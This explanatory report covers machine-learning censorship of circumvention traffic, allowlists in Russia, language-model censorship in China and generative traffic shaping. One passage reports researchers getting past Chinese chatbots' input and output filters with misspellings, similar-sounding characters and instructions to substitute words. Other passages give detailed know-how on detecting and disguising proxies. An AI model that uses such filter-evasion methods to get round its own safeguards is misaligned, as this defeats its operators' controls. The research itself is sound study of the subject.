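The researchers recorded traffic on a university's wireless network for two weeks in March and April 2022. They collected statistics on 54 million ordinary connections to about 600,000 destinations, without keeping the contents. Eight machines on the same network visited popular websites through Tor to supply known examples of circumvention traffic. Both kinds of traffic crossed the same network and recording equipment, so a classifier couldn't tell them apart by differences in where or how they were recorded.

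Real traffic was much harder to sort than laboratory traffic. The team that first designed the decision trees trained and tested them on ordinary web browsing, and its best version had a false positive rate of about 0.3%. Wails and colleagues rebuilt that version and measured a rate of 6% on the campus network, about twenty times as high. They attributed the gap to the greater variety of real traffic. A Russian filter that did well in Roskomnadzor's own tests could easily get worse in the same way when applied to a whole country's traffic.

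The version with a 3% false positive rate overall wrongly flagged 13% of connections on ports outside the thousand most common. (A port is a number that identifies which program on a server a connection is for.) A low average can therefore hide heavy damage to specialised software, which generates too few connections to affect the average much. Wails and colleagues warn that some of this rare traffic may come from critical systems. Factory controls and payment terminals are plausible examples.

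The researchers hand-tuned the tree by adding checks for specific features of obfs4, such as its most common packet size. The classifier then stayed precise even when obfs4's share of traffic was roughly a thousand times smaller, but it detected only 47% of obfs4 connections, down from 98%. When the researchers modified obfs4 so that each server could have its own packet sizes and degree of randomness, the hand-tuned classifier detected none of it.

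Their neural network performed better, though it learned which patterns mattered from only the sizes and directions of a connection's packets, up to the first 500 for obfs4. It found practically all the obfs4 connections with a false positive rate of 0.29%, a tenth of the tree's. At a base rate of 0.1%, its precision would still be 26%, so about three out of four blocked connections would not be obfs4.

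Results for Snowflake, the Tor entry method that uses volunteers' browsers, depended on which of its connections the classifier examined. Its data connections look like video calls but ran much longer than most similar traffic on campus, and the classifier recognised them with a false positive rate of about 0.006%. At a base rate of 0.1%, that gives a precision of 95%. This result might not carry over to a network with more long video calls. The short request that a Snowflake user sends to find a volunteer is a genuine TLS connection, and to catch it the classifier had to flag 18% of ordinary traffic.

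### Pooling evidence about a server

Wails and colleagues concluded that a censor should judge servers rather than individual connections. A typical Tor bridge or VPN server keeps its address for a long time and receives many connections, so a censor can combine the classifier's results from those connections.

For each server, identified by its address and port, the censor only has to keep running counts of total connections and of connections the classifier has flagged. The censor waits until there are enough connections, then compares the flagged share with a threshold halfway between the classifier's detection rate and its false positive rate. A proxy's share should be near the detection rate and an ordinary server's near the false positive rate, so the two should fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

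The number of connections needed is

m ≥ ln(4/α²) / (detection rate − false positive rate)²

where α is the chance of a mistake about one server that the censor will accept. For the neural network, which detected 96% of obfs4 connections with 0.05% false positives in a preliminary test, a one-in-a-million chance of a mistake requires 32 connections. A much weaker classifier, with 25% detection and 1.6% false positives, would need 530. A busy proxy may receive 530 connections quickly, so under this method even a poor classifier can eventually identify it. The memory required is trivial, at 14 bits per server.

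The team tested this on 410,911 servers that were not in the neural network's training data. Judging each server on a single connection wrongly classed more than a thousand innocent servers as proxies. After 20 connections there was about one such mistake, and after 30 the average was below one. The method also found all 15 proxies that the researchers had set up. Part of the drop in false alarms came from leaving out servers with too few connections to judge, but that reduced the number of servers only about tenfold, while false alarms fell about a thousandfold.

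The same idea works with the weaker decision tree. Suppose one server in a thousand is a proxy. When the tree flags a connection to a server, the probability that the server is a proxy rises from 0.1% to about 3%, because each flag multiplies the odds by 32.7. If the tree's mistakes are independent, a second flag raises the probability to 52% and a third to 97%, as high as in the laboratory mix where half the traffic was obfs4. The tree would flag three connections in a row for only 27 in every million servers that aren't proxies.

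A classifier's mistakes are not independent, though. It flags an innocent connection because of a feature, such as an unusual protocol or pattern of packet timing, that the next connection to the same server will probably share. If an ordinary server triggers a flag every time, repeat flags add no information, and the probability that a flagged server is a proxy stays at 3% even after a thousand connections. Wails and colleagues acknowledge that their formula assumes independence and that this is unlikely to hold perfectly. It held well enough on their campus, where the obfs4 classifier misclassified about 2.4 innocent servers per million, close to their target of one. But the evidence comes from two weeks at one university, and the researchers ran all 15 proxies themselves.

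Corporate VPNs are the hardest case for Russia. Kuteinikov and Antipov both expect the filter to catch them by mistake, along with cloud services. A company's VPN may run exactly the same protocol as a banned one. The classifier then identifies the traffic correctly, but it can't tell from any number of connections that the company has permission. The authorities therefore rely on a list of permitted addresses. They plan to remove any address where they find circumvention infrastructure, according to BFM.ru's *В России ужесточат проверку разрешенных VPN-сервисов*, an August 2026 report on tighter checks of permitted VPNs.

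For other servers, a censor can get round correlated mistakes by collecting a different kind of evidence. A network-industry source suggested to Kommersant that the model should only flag suspicious servers, and that the authorities should confirm each one by active probing before blocking it, as Chinese censors did with Shadowsocks. A server that only has VPN-like traffic would fail to complete the VPN's opening exchange, so the probe would clear it however often the model had flagged it. The probe would also clear proxies built to resist probing.

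Pooling fails if a server doesn't stay at one address long enough. Wails and colleagues recommend short-lived proxies, like those Snowflake uses, and protocols that differ from server to server. A tool can also target the classifier directly by shaping its traffic to resemble ordinary traffic.

### How much damage a censor will accept

Low precision rules out a filter only if the censor cares about the innocent connections it breaks. If a government considers blocking one proxy connection worth disrupting 31 innocent ones, it needs a precision of only 1/32, or about 3%, which the decision tree achieves at a base rate of 0.1%. A government that would accept only one disrupted connection for each proxy connection blocked would need 50% precision. For that, at the same base rate, the tree's false positive rate would have to fall from 3% to about 0.1%.

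The MESA researcher who thought the Great Firewall could tolerate a false positive rate of up to 0.6% was implicitly accepting low precision. If proxies make up 0.1% of connections (the base rate) and the filter detects 98% of them, only 14% of the connections it blocks are proxies, which means it blocks about six innocent connections for every proxy. China's rule-based detector limited the harm by examining only addresses belonging to certain hosting companies. Proxies are more common at those addresses, so this also raised the base rate. Roskomnadzor could do the same, or it could slow suspicious connections instead of cutting them, so that users blame their internet provider.

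The only estimate of current errors in Russia is weak. A source in the network industry told Kommersant that the rate was 5–6%, and warned that when volumes are large, even a small percentage means a lot of legitimate traffic is blocked. It is unclear what the percentage refers to. If 5–6% of all blocks are mistaken, the present system has a precision of about 95%, which is very good. If instead the TSPU wrongly block 5–6% of ordinary connections, about one in 18 would fail, and Russians would notice constantly. The first reading seems more likely, but an unnamed source's estimate isn't enough to confirm it. Another Kommersant source, in the IT industry, expects AI to block more VPNs but also to cause many false alarms, especially early in training.

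The clearest cases of wrongful blocking in Russia are older and involved no machine learning. In April 2018 Roskomnadzor tried to stop Telegram by blocking millions of Amazon and Google addresses, which knocked out many unrelated services that shared them. In March 2021 it used the TSPU to slow Twitter, but a badly written rule for Twitter's short links also matched any domain ending in "t.com", including microsoft.com and reddit.com.

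No public case yet links a wrongful block to the new model. Such a link would be hard to prove, because Roskomnadzor doesn't publish its full list of blocked protocols or the criteria it uses to detect them. A company whose VPN stops working can't easily tell whether the cause is a trained model, an old signature or a fault at its provider. Outsiders could work out the rule behind the errors of 2018 and 2021 from the pattern of broken sites, but a model that scores traffic on dozens of weak clues would leave a much less obvious pattern.

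### Allowlists during mobile shutdowns

The Russian authorities have shown that they will accept far more damage than a bad classifier would cause. When they shut down mobile internet in an area, only the services on their allowlist are meant to stay up. A complete shutdown blocks all traffic, so its detection rate and false positive rate are both 100%, and its precision equals the base rate. An allowlist lowers the false positive rate by sparing the ordinary traffic that the government and businesses would miss most.

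By November 2026 the list had grown to more than 900 services, according to Kommersant's *Шадаев заявил о близости предела для расширения «белого списка»* (2026). It includes the search company Yandex, the marketplaces Avito and Ozon, the state services portal and the national instant payment system. The digital ministry draws it up from popular Russian sites and from proposals by federal and regional authorities, and the security agencies must approve it. Digital minister Maksut Shadaev said on 12 November that the list was close to its technical limit because of constraints on operators' networks.

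The allowlist has 900 places for the whole Russian internet, so most businesses are left out. Monakhova reports in *Минцифры готовит единый свод правил для включения в «белые списки»* that some complain the selection is opaque, and that the ministry is drafting common requirements for joining. An allowlist's false alarms are predictable, because any shop that isn't on the list loses its mobile customers in every shutdown. When a filter blocks a shop because its traffic happens to look like a VPN's, the owner may never find out why the connections fail.

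People can also get around allowlists, because a listed site often shares a hosting company's address range with servers that anyone can rent, and a proxy on one of those servers may stay reachable when the rest of the internet is down. In August 2026 the ministry asked internet providers and web-protection companies for the addresses of all listed services so that it could move them into separate blocks of addresses, according to Infox.ru's *Минцифры готовит чистки «белых списков» для борьбы с обходом* (2026). Once the listed services have their own addresses, operators can shut out these proxies with a simple address check. During a mobile shutdown, a protester could then still pay for groceries but could send messages only through services that the security agencies had approved.

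## Language models that read and remove posts in China

Once a government has moved people onto approved services, the companies running those services can read what people write, so the government doesn't need to find tunnels in encrypted traffic. China has worked this way for years. Batke and Edelson explain in *II. Service-Level Censorship* that group messages on WeChat and posts on Weibo, a platform similar to X, stay inside the domestic network and don't pass through the Great Firewall. Private companies censor them instead.

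### What the censors look for

The most careful evidence on what Chinese censors remove predates language models. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism But Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) downloaded posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services before censors could reach them, then checked which had disappeared. They analysed 11.4 million posts. King (2014) described the method in a talk, *Reverse Engineering Chinese Censorship*. The team followed 85 topics from January to July 2011 and found 87 bursts, in which posting rose about three standard deviations above its usual level. They compared the share of posts removed during each burst with the share removed on the same topic at other times.

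Censors removed far more posts when a burst of posts concerned an event with "collective action potential". The term covered offline protests and crowds, people who had organised them before, and nationalist causes that had already led to protests. Posts about the arrest of the dissident artist Ai Weiwei and about protests in Inner Mongolia disappeared in large numbers, whether they supported or attacked the government. Censors mostly left up arguments about the one-child policy and a rise in power prices. They removed posts about a rush to buy salt after an earthquake, although the rush drew crowds for reasons that had little to do with opposing the state. Pornography and criticism of the censors were exceptions, since both were removed all the time. One burst of posts about the censors came after students threw shoes at Fang Binxing, the Great Firewall's designer.

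This method couldn't detect posts that a site's software had held back before publication. King, Pan and Roberts (2014) included those posts by running an experiment, reported in *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*. They opened two accounts on each of 100 Chinese sites and submitted 1,200 handwritten posts between April and July 2013, randomly assigning which account posted what. Some posts were about current protests and similar events, and others were about ordinary policy news with the same keywords. Each group included posts for and against the government. Writing about a collective action event raised the chance of censorship by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points, depending on the event. Supporting the government made no consistent difference.

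The automatic filters contributed almost nothing to this result, although 66 of the 100 sites used them and they held back 40% of all submissions. They worked by matching keywords, and they held back posts about protests hardly more often than other posts. If anything, they held back posts that praised the government slightly more often. Human censors then read the held posts and corrected the filters' mistakes, usually within a day or two.

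The researchers also set up their own private social media site and asked the software company's support staff how to comply with the rules. The staff recommended two or three censors for every 50,000 users. From that, King and colleagues estimated in a draft of the paper that Chinese internet companies employed 50,000 to 75,000 censors. In 2013, then, human censors had to separate calls to protest from complaints about policy, which was expensive.

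Later work has weakened the claim that criticism alone was safe. In *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019) point out that many of the posts in the 2013 study coincided with official campaigns inviting the public to criticise policy proposals. Censors may tolerate criticism that the state has asked for but remove unsolicited criticism. Gueorguiev and Malesky conclude that the data support only a more cautious version of the original thesis.

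Some recent censorship also fits the thesis badly. In September 2025, microphones at a military parade in Beijing picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. Law (2026), a former Hong Kong legislator, reports in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* that a WeChat user afterward sent a colleague a joke about Xi and immortality. The joke stayed visible on the sender's computer but vanished from the sender's phone, and the colleague never received it. It was unlikely to start a protest. One anecdote can't overturn an experiment with 1,200 posts, but the experiment is 13 years old and covered public posts, not private messages.

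### How three filters would read one invitation

Suppose someone in a Chinese city posts, "Lovely evening for a stroll. Meet at the fountain at seven, and bring a sheet of A4 in case it rains." Chinese protesters held up blank sheets of paper during demonstrations against COVID restrictions, so local readers may well read this as a call to protest.

A keyword list would let through a post containing "stroll", "fountain" and "A4", because all three are innocent words. Once censors noticed, they could add "A4" to the list, but they would then also block posts from stationery shops and from students asking where to print an essay.

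A trained classifier would compare the post with examples that censors had labelled. If the training data included posts from the blank-paper protests, the combination of paper, a place and a time might push the score over the threshold. A classifier trained before those protests would not have learned to connect paper with dissent. To retrain it, the company would have to collect and label new examples while the protest was under way.

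A language model could notice that a sheet of paper is no use in the rain and suspect that an invitation that mentions both means something else. A censor could also give the model written instructions to flag any post that might bring people together in public, whatever its politics. King and colleagues inferred a similar rule from the behaviour of human censors. If a new symbol appeared overnight, adding one sentence to the instructions would cover it by morning. The model could still be wrong, because an art teacher might post much the same invitation to a sketching class. A human censor could make the same mistake without knowing who wrote the post and what their friends were discussing.

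### The dataset on an open server

In March 2025 the news site TechCrunch reported evidence that someone in China was using language models to sort news for political monitoring. The evidence was a dataset that Marc Hofer, who writes the newsletter NetAskari, had found on an unsecured server. It is about 300 gigabytes and contains 133,000 items, according to Global Voices in *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system*.

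China Media Project (2025), a research group that studies Chinese media, examined a small part of the data. Each item pairs an article with the same instructions to a language model. The instructions cast the model as a "meticulous and serious data annotator for public sentiment management" and tell it to put the article into one of 38 categories. Some categories are mundane, such as culture and sports. The three with the highest priority are military information, social developments and current political affairs.

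The social category covers "social problems, livelihood contradictions, emergencies", the sort of news that can start a protest. One article filed there gave advice to families whose relatives the Shanghai police had detained without charge. Taiwan's political situation, listed under the political category, is the only explicit example in the 38 descriptions. The articles date from roughly February to December 2024 and range from state media announcements to sensational opinion pieces. The sorting doesn't depend on whether an article is accurate, and it isn't always consistent, since stories about officials sentenced for corruption appeared in both the social and the political category.

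The files show that someone designed this system and gathered material for it. China Media Project pasted the prompt and an article into Ernie Bot, Baidu's chatbot, and got back a category in a machine-readable format, so the instructions work.

The system's builder can only be inferred. The server had links to Baidu, but China Media Project couldn't confirm that the data came from the company or whether a regulator had dictated the categories. Its article still says the dataset "strongly suggests" that Baidu is automating the work of human reviewers, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

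The files also don't show that anyone used the system to delete posts. According to the prompt, the articles are sorted for "public opinion monitoring services". This is an established industry in China, whose companies watch online discussion and warn clients about trouble. It grew after 2007, when parents searching for missing children exposed slave labour at brick kilns in Shanxi and public anger spread faster than censors could contain it. By 2013 local governments made up 57% of its clients. A client might respond to a warning by ordering deletions, but could also send police or sack an official. The labels may instead have been meant to train a smaller, cheaper classifier. Xiao Qiang, a censorship researcher at Berkeley, told reporters that a model trained on such instructions "would significantly improve" state control of information.

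There is firmer evidence that automated reading is in use, though it gives less detail about the models involved. According to Global Voices, OpenAI has reported that some Chinese users used its models to monitor social media for comments critical of China. In *AI-tocracy*, Cao, Li and Yue (2025) analyse an automated censorship system that a leading Chinese internet company developed and sells. Law writes that WeChat, Weibo and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, use AI to scan text, images and video.

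### What it costs to read everything

Cost used to prevent language models from reading every post on a large platform, but a rough calculation shows that it is no longer a serious obstacle. Model providers charge by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. In 2025 DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens of output from its R1 model, according to Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*. Providers usually charge less for text a model reads than for text it writes, so applying the output price to both gives a deliberately high estimate.

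Assume that a platform receives 100 million posts a day, and that each one takes 500 tokens, including the instructions and a one-word verdict.

100,000,000 posts × 500 tokens × $2.19 per 1,000,000 tokens = $109,500 a day

That is about $40 million a year. If the model wrote 500 tokens of reasoning before each verdict, the cost would double. A platform could cut the original cost by 98%, to about $2,200 a day, by using a small classifier to select the most suspicious 2% of posts for the language model to read. These estimates use a price that is more than a year old, and models of similar quality have since become cheaper.

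Human reviewers would cost far more than the language model. A reviewer who spends ten seconds on each post gets through 2,880 in an eight-hour shift, so 100 million posts would need about 34,700 reviewers a day. The model would be cheaper unless each reviewer earned less than about $3.15 a day. The Chinese state could easily afford the model. Law cites a Taiwanese institute's estimate that China spent $198.5 billion on "stability maintenance", its term for domestic security, in 2019. The model's $40 million cost is 0.02% of that.

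Law doubts that AI has cut the total cost of control by much, because companies still need people to make the final decision on ambiguous posts. How many people they need depends on how often the models are wrong.

### Coded language and false alarms

Chinese internet users often disguise sensitive words, typically by swapping in characters that sound similar. Researchers have tested how well models recognize these disguises, though mostly on insults and restaurant reviews. For *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, Wan, Li and Huang (2026) collected 7,744 Chinese reviews from Google Maps, 900 of which contained coded language. The title comes from a reviewer who wrote "newspaper eat" (*bao chi*) because it sounds like "not tasty" (*bu hao chi*) said quickly.

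Five models classified each review as coded or not. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash found 92% of the coded reviews, but only 67% of the reviews it flagged were coded. DeepSeek-V3.2 found 79%, and 77% of the reviews it flagged were coded. An Alibaba model small enough to run on a modest machine missed more than half. When the writer had replaced a word with a real word that sounded like it, DeepSeek-V3.2 identified this type of code only 46% of the time. Such substitutions were the most common kind in the dataset, and they are hard to spot because the sentence still looks normal.

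These scores would be much worse on ordinary posts because coded language is rare there, just as a good VPN detector produces mostly false alarms when few connections use a VPN. About 12% of the reviews in the dataset are coded, because the researchers went looking for them. When they read 5,391 unselected restaurant reviews, they found 19 coded ones, or 0.35%. If the test covered the whole dataset, DeepSeek-V3.2's results imply a false positive rate of about 3.1%. At a base rate of 0.35%, its precision would fall from 77% to about 8%.

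On a platform with 100 million posts a day, the model would correctly flag about 280,000 coded posts and wrongly flag about 3.1 million ordinary ones. The real number of false alarms would probably be lower, since the dataset includes many reviews that the researchers picked because they looked coded. Even with 3.1 million false alarms, about 1,200 reviewers could check all the flagged posts at ten seconds each, compared with 34,700 to read every post. The model could therefore save a censorship department most of its payroll, but with 8% precision it is useless for automatic deletion unless the platform accepts deleting about a dozen posts to catch one coded post.

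Better methods are already available. The method in *Breaking the Cloak!* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2025) searches a text for anything that sounds like an entry on a list of toxic words. It needs no training, but it can only recover words already on the list. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) added a description of the main ways people disguise meaning to the prompts of three language models. The models detected coded language better with this description than with four older descriptions or none, both in 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky and in 800 Chinese reviews. A censor could copy the improvement by pasting a page of text into a prompt. Today's models are also stronger than the ones Wan and colleagues tested, so the scores from that study are best read as a lower limit.

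Repression may make censorship software less accurate. Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University, calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. People who fear punishment censor themselves or use coded language, which leaves fewer clear examples of dissent to train on. Yang tested the idea with data on Chinese censorship, and an abstract quoted by Marginal Revolution in *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) reports that the software became less accurate as earlier repression increased. It did even worse in a crisis, when people suddenly say what they think. More data didn't easily fix the problem, although text from freer countries helped.

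The argument is strongest for a classifier trained only on domestic posts. A large language model has been trained on protest calls from all over the world, and its operator can explain the local situation in the prompt, but it can still miss a newly invented slogan. Law suggests that Chinese people who post on Western platforms should write plainly instead of using the codes common at home, so that censors can't collect those codes as training data.

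*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026), an article in the Journal of Democracy, argues that no threshold for flagging posts is safe for a ruler, because false alarms create resentment and missed posts may be real threats. It says that China keeps tightening its controls and then abruptly loosening them. Human reviewers reduce the problem on quiet days by sorting out the doubtful cases. During a protest, the number of doubtful posts jumps while the number of reviewers stays the same, so the company has to publish posts unread, delete them unread or let them wait, which is as bad as deletion for a message about where to meet that night.

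### Asking a Chinese chatbot about a protest

People also ask chatbots for news, and Chinese law makes the companies that run them responsible for the answers. Ablove and colleagues studied how companies comply by testing five chatbots: Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao (ByteDance), Kimi (Moonshot AI) and Qwen (Alibaba). With three experts on Chinese censorship, they wrote 80 sensitive questions, each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. In March 2025, they used a program to enter all 240 versions on each chatbot's website five times, always in a new chat.

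The researchers also decrypted the traffic between their own browser and the company's servers, so they could compare what the server sent with what appeared on the screen and see where a block occurred. A chatbot with web search handles a question in stages, and the companies have placed filters at each one.

An input filter checks a question before the model processes it. In every service except Baidu-Chat, these filters blocked the same questions on all five runs. DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen all blocked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" in either form of Chinese. They also blocked a question about "May 35th", a code for the date of the massacre, 4 June.

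Some services also block at the search stage. Baidu-Chat sometimes stopped before showing any results. Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek and Kimi also sometimes fetched a list of web pages and then declined to answer.

An output filter checks the answer as the model writes it. If it finds something objectionable, the website deletes the text and shows an error or suggests a new topic. DeepSeek accepted the question "Who is the leader of China?" but often withdrew its answer, evidently because the answer contained Xi Jinping's name. Output filters were inconsistent because the model words its answer differently each time. Of 349 questions that an output filter blocked at least once, only 29 were blocked on all five runs.

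| Service | Questions blocked at least once, of 240 | What still reached the user's computer |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 | Full answers, with most of the text hidden on the page |
| Kimi | 117 | Partial answers, and an average of 27 search links per question |
| DeepSeek | 88 | Almost complete answers |
| Qwen | 62 | Almost complete answers |
| Doubao | 14 | Most of the answer, in the few cases of output blocking |

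The links that leaked included pages from Wikipedia, the New York Times and China Digital Times, all of which the Great Firewall blocks.

These companies make some of China's best language models, but the filters on those models behave much like old keyword lists. Every question that an input filter blocked contained a word or combination of words that triggered the filter even without the rest of the question. The researchers got past all the input filters with misspellings in English and similar-sounding characters in Chinese. They got past the output filters by telling the model to use substitute words or misspell its whole answer, which eventually worked for every question.

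Ablove and colleagues think the companies rely on such crude filters because training a model to avoid a topic doesn't work reliably enough to satisfy the law. They asked Qwen five times in Chinese why the foreign minister Qin Gang had been dismissed. One answer was that he hadn't been dismissed and that this was a normal rotation of officials. The other four mentioned the reports of an extramarital affair.

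A chatbot will refuse every time a user asks about a famous protest, because the event's name is easy to put on a list. If the protest is less well known, asking again or rewording the question may well produce an answer. Most users will never see the leaked text, because reading it requires intercepting their own traffic, although a blocked answer sometimes stays on the screen for a moment. They may not even realise that a filter was involved, because DeepSeek's input block looks like an ordinary refusal and comes with no warning.

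A model can't know from its training about a protest that started yesterday, so it has to search, and the search may find only what the censors have left online. Baidu's own sites supplied 45% of Baidu-Chat's links from the most common domains, and ByteDance's news platform supplied 22% of Doubao's. In August 2025 a filmed case of teenage bullying set off street protests. Censors quickly removed videos and comments about the protests from social media, and by 5 August Weibo was blocking searches about the incident, according to China Media Project. It describes the control of chatbots as a less visible part of the same response. Weibo and Baidu have also built DeepSeek into their search pages, so people may get a chatbot's version of events without choosing to ask one.

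Asking a chatbot a question can also expose the user. Many Chinese chatbots require a phone number, which in China is tied to an identity card. Doubao sent the user's IP address and country to servers in China, and Baidu-Chat's check for automated users transmitted the full question. Ablove and colleagues found no evidence that police use these records, but they didn't look for any. They ran their tests from outside mainland China, so users inside it may face different filters. All five services have changed since the tests.

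### Protest content outside China

Platforms outside China have their own reasons to automate removal. Under India's three-hour takedown deadline, for example, a company may use software to remove a protest video and deal with complaints later. A protester would then depend on the same kind of error-prone model as a Weibo user, and an appeal might succeed only after the march is over. The deadline isn't evidence that a platform has removed protest posts this way.

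Researchers have found political restrictions spreading through American chatbots too. A report by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, found that American models sometimes acted as if an authoritarian country's restrictions applied to users who lived elsewhere, which the board calls "censorship-by-proxy" (Fortune, 2026). Another team used 6,051 prompts to compare how older OpenAI and Anthropic models described 37 countries. The models tended to describe countries with less press freedom more favorably in the country's main language than in English, probably because state-controlled media make up more of the available training text in that language. An exile who asks about a protest back home may therefore get a more critical answer in English.

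## Generative models that disguise circumvention traffic

Protesters who want to avoid state-controlled platforms often need a proxy, but a traffic classifier may recognise the proxy connection from the sizes, order and timing of its packets. Developers can respond with traffic shaping, which changes these features so that the connection resembles ordinary traffic. In 2026 three research groups reported using generative models to shape traffic. These models learn the patterns in a set of examples and produce new examples like them.

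### What encryption leaves visible

Encrypting a message scrambles its bytes but barely changes its length. When someone taps a link, the phone sends a request of a few hundred bytes, and the website responds with a burst of full packets of up to 1,460 bytes each. After encryption, a short request is still followed by a long response. A tool could hide this pattern by sending packets of equal size at a constant rate, but that would waste mobile data and look unusual.

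Proxies add patterns of their own, such as a TLS handshake inside another one, and a delay before each answer. A proxy's operating system acknowledges each packet from the user immediately, but the proxy can't answer until it has fetched a response from the real website. An ordinary website doesn't need this extra step, so its answers tend to follow the acknowledgement sooner. obfs4 can add random delays as a disguise, but Hussain and colleagues note that these can make the gap between acknowledgement and answer more noticeable.

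### Why random shapes and imitation failed

obfs4 and its predecessor ScrambleSuit vary packet sizes and delays at random, in a different way on each server, so that one fingerprint won't fit them all. The trouble is that very little ordinary traffic looks random. Wang, Dyer and colleagues, in *Seeing through Network-Protocol Obfuscation* (2015), tested detection methods on about 14 million connections from a university campus. By checking the length and randomness of the first packet alone, they caught every obfs4 connection and wrongly flagged 0.2% of ordinary ones. China's detector of November 2021 relies on much the same weakness.

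Other developers tried to imitate one popular application that a censor would hesitate to block. SkypeMorph gave Tor traffic the packet sizes and timing of a Skype video call. Houmansadr, Brubaker and Shmatikov, in *The Parrot is Dead* (2013), showed that a censor could recognise it from a single connection, because a real Skype call also keeps a separate control channel open and SkypeMorph had none. Adding a fake channel wouldn't have been enough, because the two channels in a real call react to each other, and a censor could disturb one and check whether the other responded. StegoTorus, which pretended to be a web server, didn't behave like any web server in use. An imitator has to reproduce every quirk and bug of a particular program, because a censor can detect the imitation from a few mistakes.

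Houmansadr and colleagues recommended running the genuine application and hiding data inside it. In a mailing-list post on their paper, the Tor developer George Kadianakis (2013) likewise proposed putting a real browser at the user's end and a real web server at the other. *Balboa* (Rosen, Parker and Malozemoff, 2021) says that circumvention traffic can either resemble no known protocol or resemble a known one. Balboa takes the second approach, replacing the contents of a real application's traffic with hidden data of the same length. The traffic keeps its genuine shape, but somebody has to keep the cover application running.

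Traffic from genuine software can still have a recognizable pattern. The Tor transport meek used real encrypted web connections to Google and Amazon, but Wang and colleagues detected 98% of them from packet sizes and timing, with false positive rates of 0.02% or less. They also found that some tests for bad imitations work poorly in practice. One flagged up to 37% of ordinary traffic, because many legitimate programs also break the standards. They concluded that the advantage goes to whichever side can adapt to the other.

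### A different server for each proxy to copy

CenShaper, built by Hussain and colleagues, combines randomness with imitation. Each proxy copies the traffic of a different real TLS server, so each should look ordinary, and a censor who learns to recognise one proxy should learn little about the rest.

To find out whether real servers differ enough for this, the researchers recorded about 12 million connections at a regional US internet provider that serves around a million people. They kept packet sizes, directions and timings along with server names and addresses, but no contents and no customer addresses. They turned the first 20 data packets of each connection into a row of numbers, so that they could measure the distance between any two connections. For two servers A and B they then calculated

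H = 1 − (average distance within A + average distance within B) / (2 × average distance between A and B)

H is 0 when the two servers' traffic is alike, meaning that a connection to A is as close to a connection to B as to another connection to A. H rises towards 1 as their traffic becomes more different.

Two servers picked at random had a median H of 29%. For servers of the same service at different addresses, the median was only 0.36%, and a typical server's traffic changed by less than 0.4% over three days. Nearly every server also differed from the overall mix of TLS traffic, so a tool that makes all its proxies resemble average traffic, as the earlier system ProxyShaper did, could make them stand out. Given ten connections at once, a simple test could tell almost any server from the general mix more than 95% of the time.

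CenShaper generates its disguises with decision trees trained on 8,000 connections to many servers. Each tree applies tests to the packets so far, such as whether the last one was full, to reach a list of what came next in the training connections and how often. The generator draws the next packet from that list. To give a proxy its own disguise without retraining the trees, a developer keeps the tests and replaces the counts with those from 160 recorded connections to the server the proxy will imitate.

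The user's device and the proxy must follow the same schedule, but negotiating it would give the censor something new to detect. Both therefore derive the same random seed from the secret they set up in their TLS handshake. The trees store whole-number counts, so the two ends compute identical schedules, whereas small rounding differences between a phone and a server could make a neural network produce different ones. If the user has too little data waiting to fill a scheduled packet, CenShaper adds padding. If there is too much, it sends what fits and holds the rest for later packets. It stops shaping after the first 20 data packets.

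### Detection with and without the list of disguises

Hussain and colleagues had an automated browser visit 2,000 popular websites through five proxy protocols, using disguises copied from 100 servers. They set every detector to a false positive rate of 1%, at which random guessing would catch 1% of proxy connections. The known attack on nested handshakes caught 86–90% of unshaped connections, depending on the protocol, and about 3% of shaped ones. At a false positive rate of 5%, it caught about 17% of shaped connections.

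A censor could also train a new classifier on CenShaper's own output. The researchers tried four kinds, and the best was XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. They tested it first on generated schedules and then on connections between two real machines.

| What the classifier had seen in training | Generated schedules detected | Real connections detected |
|---|---|---|
| No imitation of the same service | 8.5% | 8.2% |
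| The same service imitated from another address | 29% | 42% |
| Imitations of every server in the test | 56% | 77% |

Real connections were easier to catch partly because of tiny timing errors. When the classifier received delays to the nearest 10 milliseconds instead of the nearest one, the figure fell from 77% to 60%. The test also excluded the effects of network congestion, which would blur a real censor's timings, so 77% may be somewhat high for equipment at a national gateway.

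The 77% shows how much of the protection depends on keeping the disguises secret. The proxies in the last row were no worse disguised than those in the first, but the censor knew which disguises to expect. Anyone who obtained a provider's full list of disguises could generate unlimited examples and train a classifier on them, so the provider has to guard the list as carefully as the proxies' addresses. A censor who signs up as an ordinary user gains much less, because that user receives one address and one disguise. The disguise helps to find other proxies only if they copy the same service, which the design forbids. A large provider would therefore need many services to copy. Lantern runs thousands of proxies, while the tests used servers with 177 different names.

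Even with the full list, a censor who blocked individual connections would block about 13 ordinary ones for every proxy connection if 0.1% of connections used a proxy.

Pooling evidence about each server is more dangerous to CenShaper, whose results are all for single connections. According to the formula that Wails and colleagues derived for pooling, a censor that accepts a one-in-a-million chance of a mistake needs 51 connections at a 77% detection rate and about 5,600 at 8.2%. Each page visit in the CenShaper tests produced about 15 connections, so fewer than 400 visits would supply 5,600. Pooling would be less precise in practice, because the errors are probably not independent. Still, a busy proxy may not stay hidden for long even at an 8.2% detection rate.

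### Fooling a substitute classifier

*NetGuise* (Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2026) starts from the censor's classifier instead of from real servers. Small, deliberate changes to an input can make a trained classifier mislabel it, and NetGuise learns which changes to make to a connection. The assumed censor identifies the application behind each connection from the first 30 packets and blocks some applications. The evader can't inspect or query the censor's classifier, so NetGuise trains a substitute on its own recordings and learns changes that fool it. These changes are intended to fool the real classifier too. An earlier system, Amoeba, needs feedback from the classifier as it works, which a censor is unlikely to provide.

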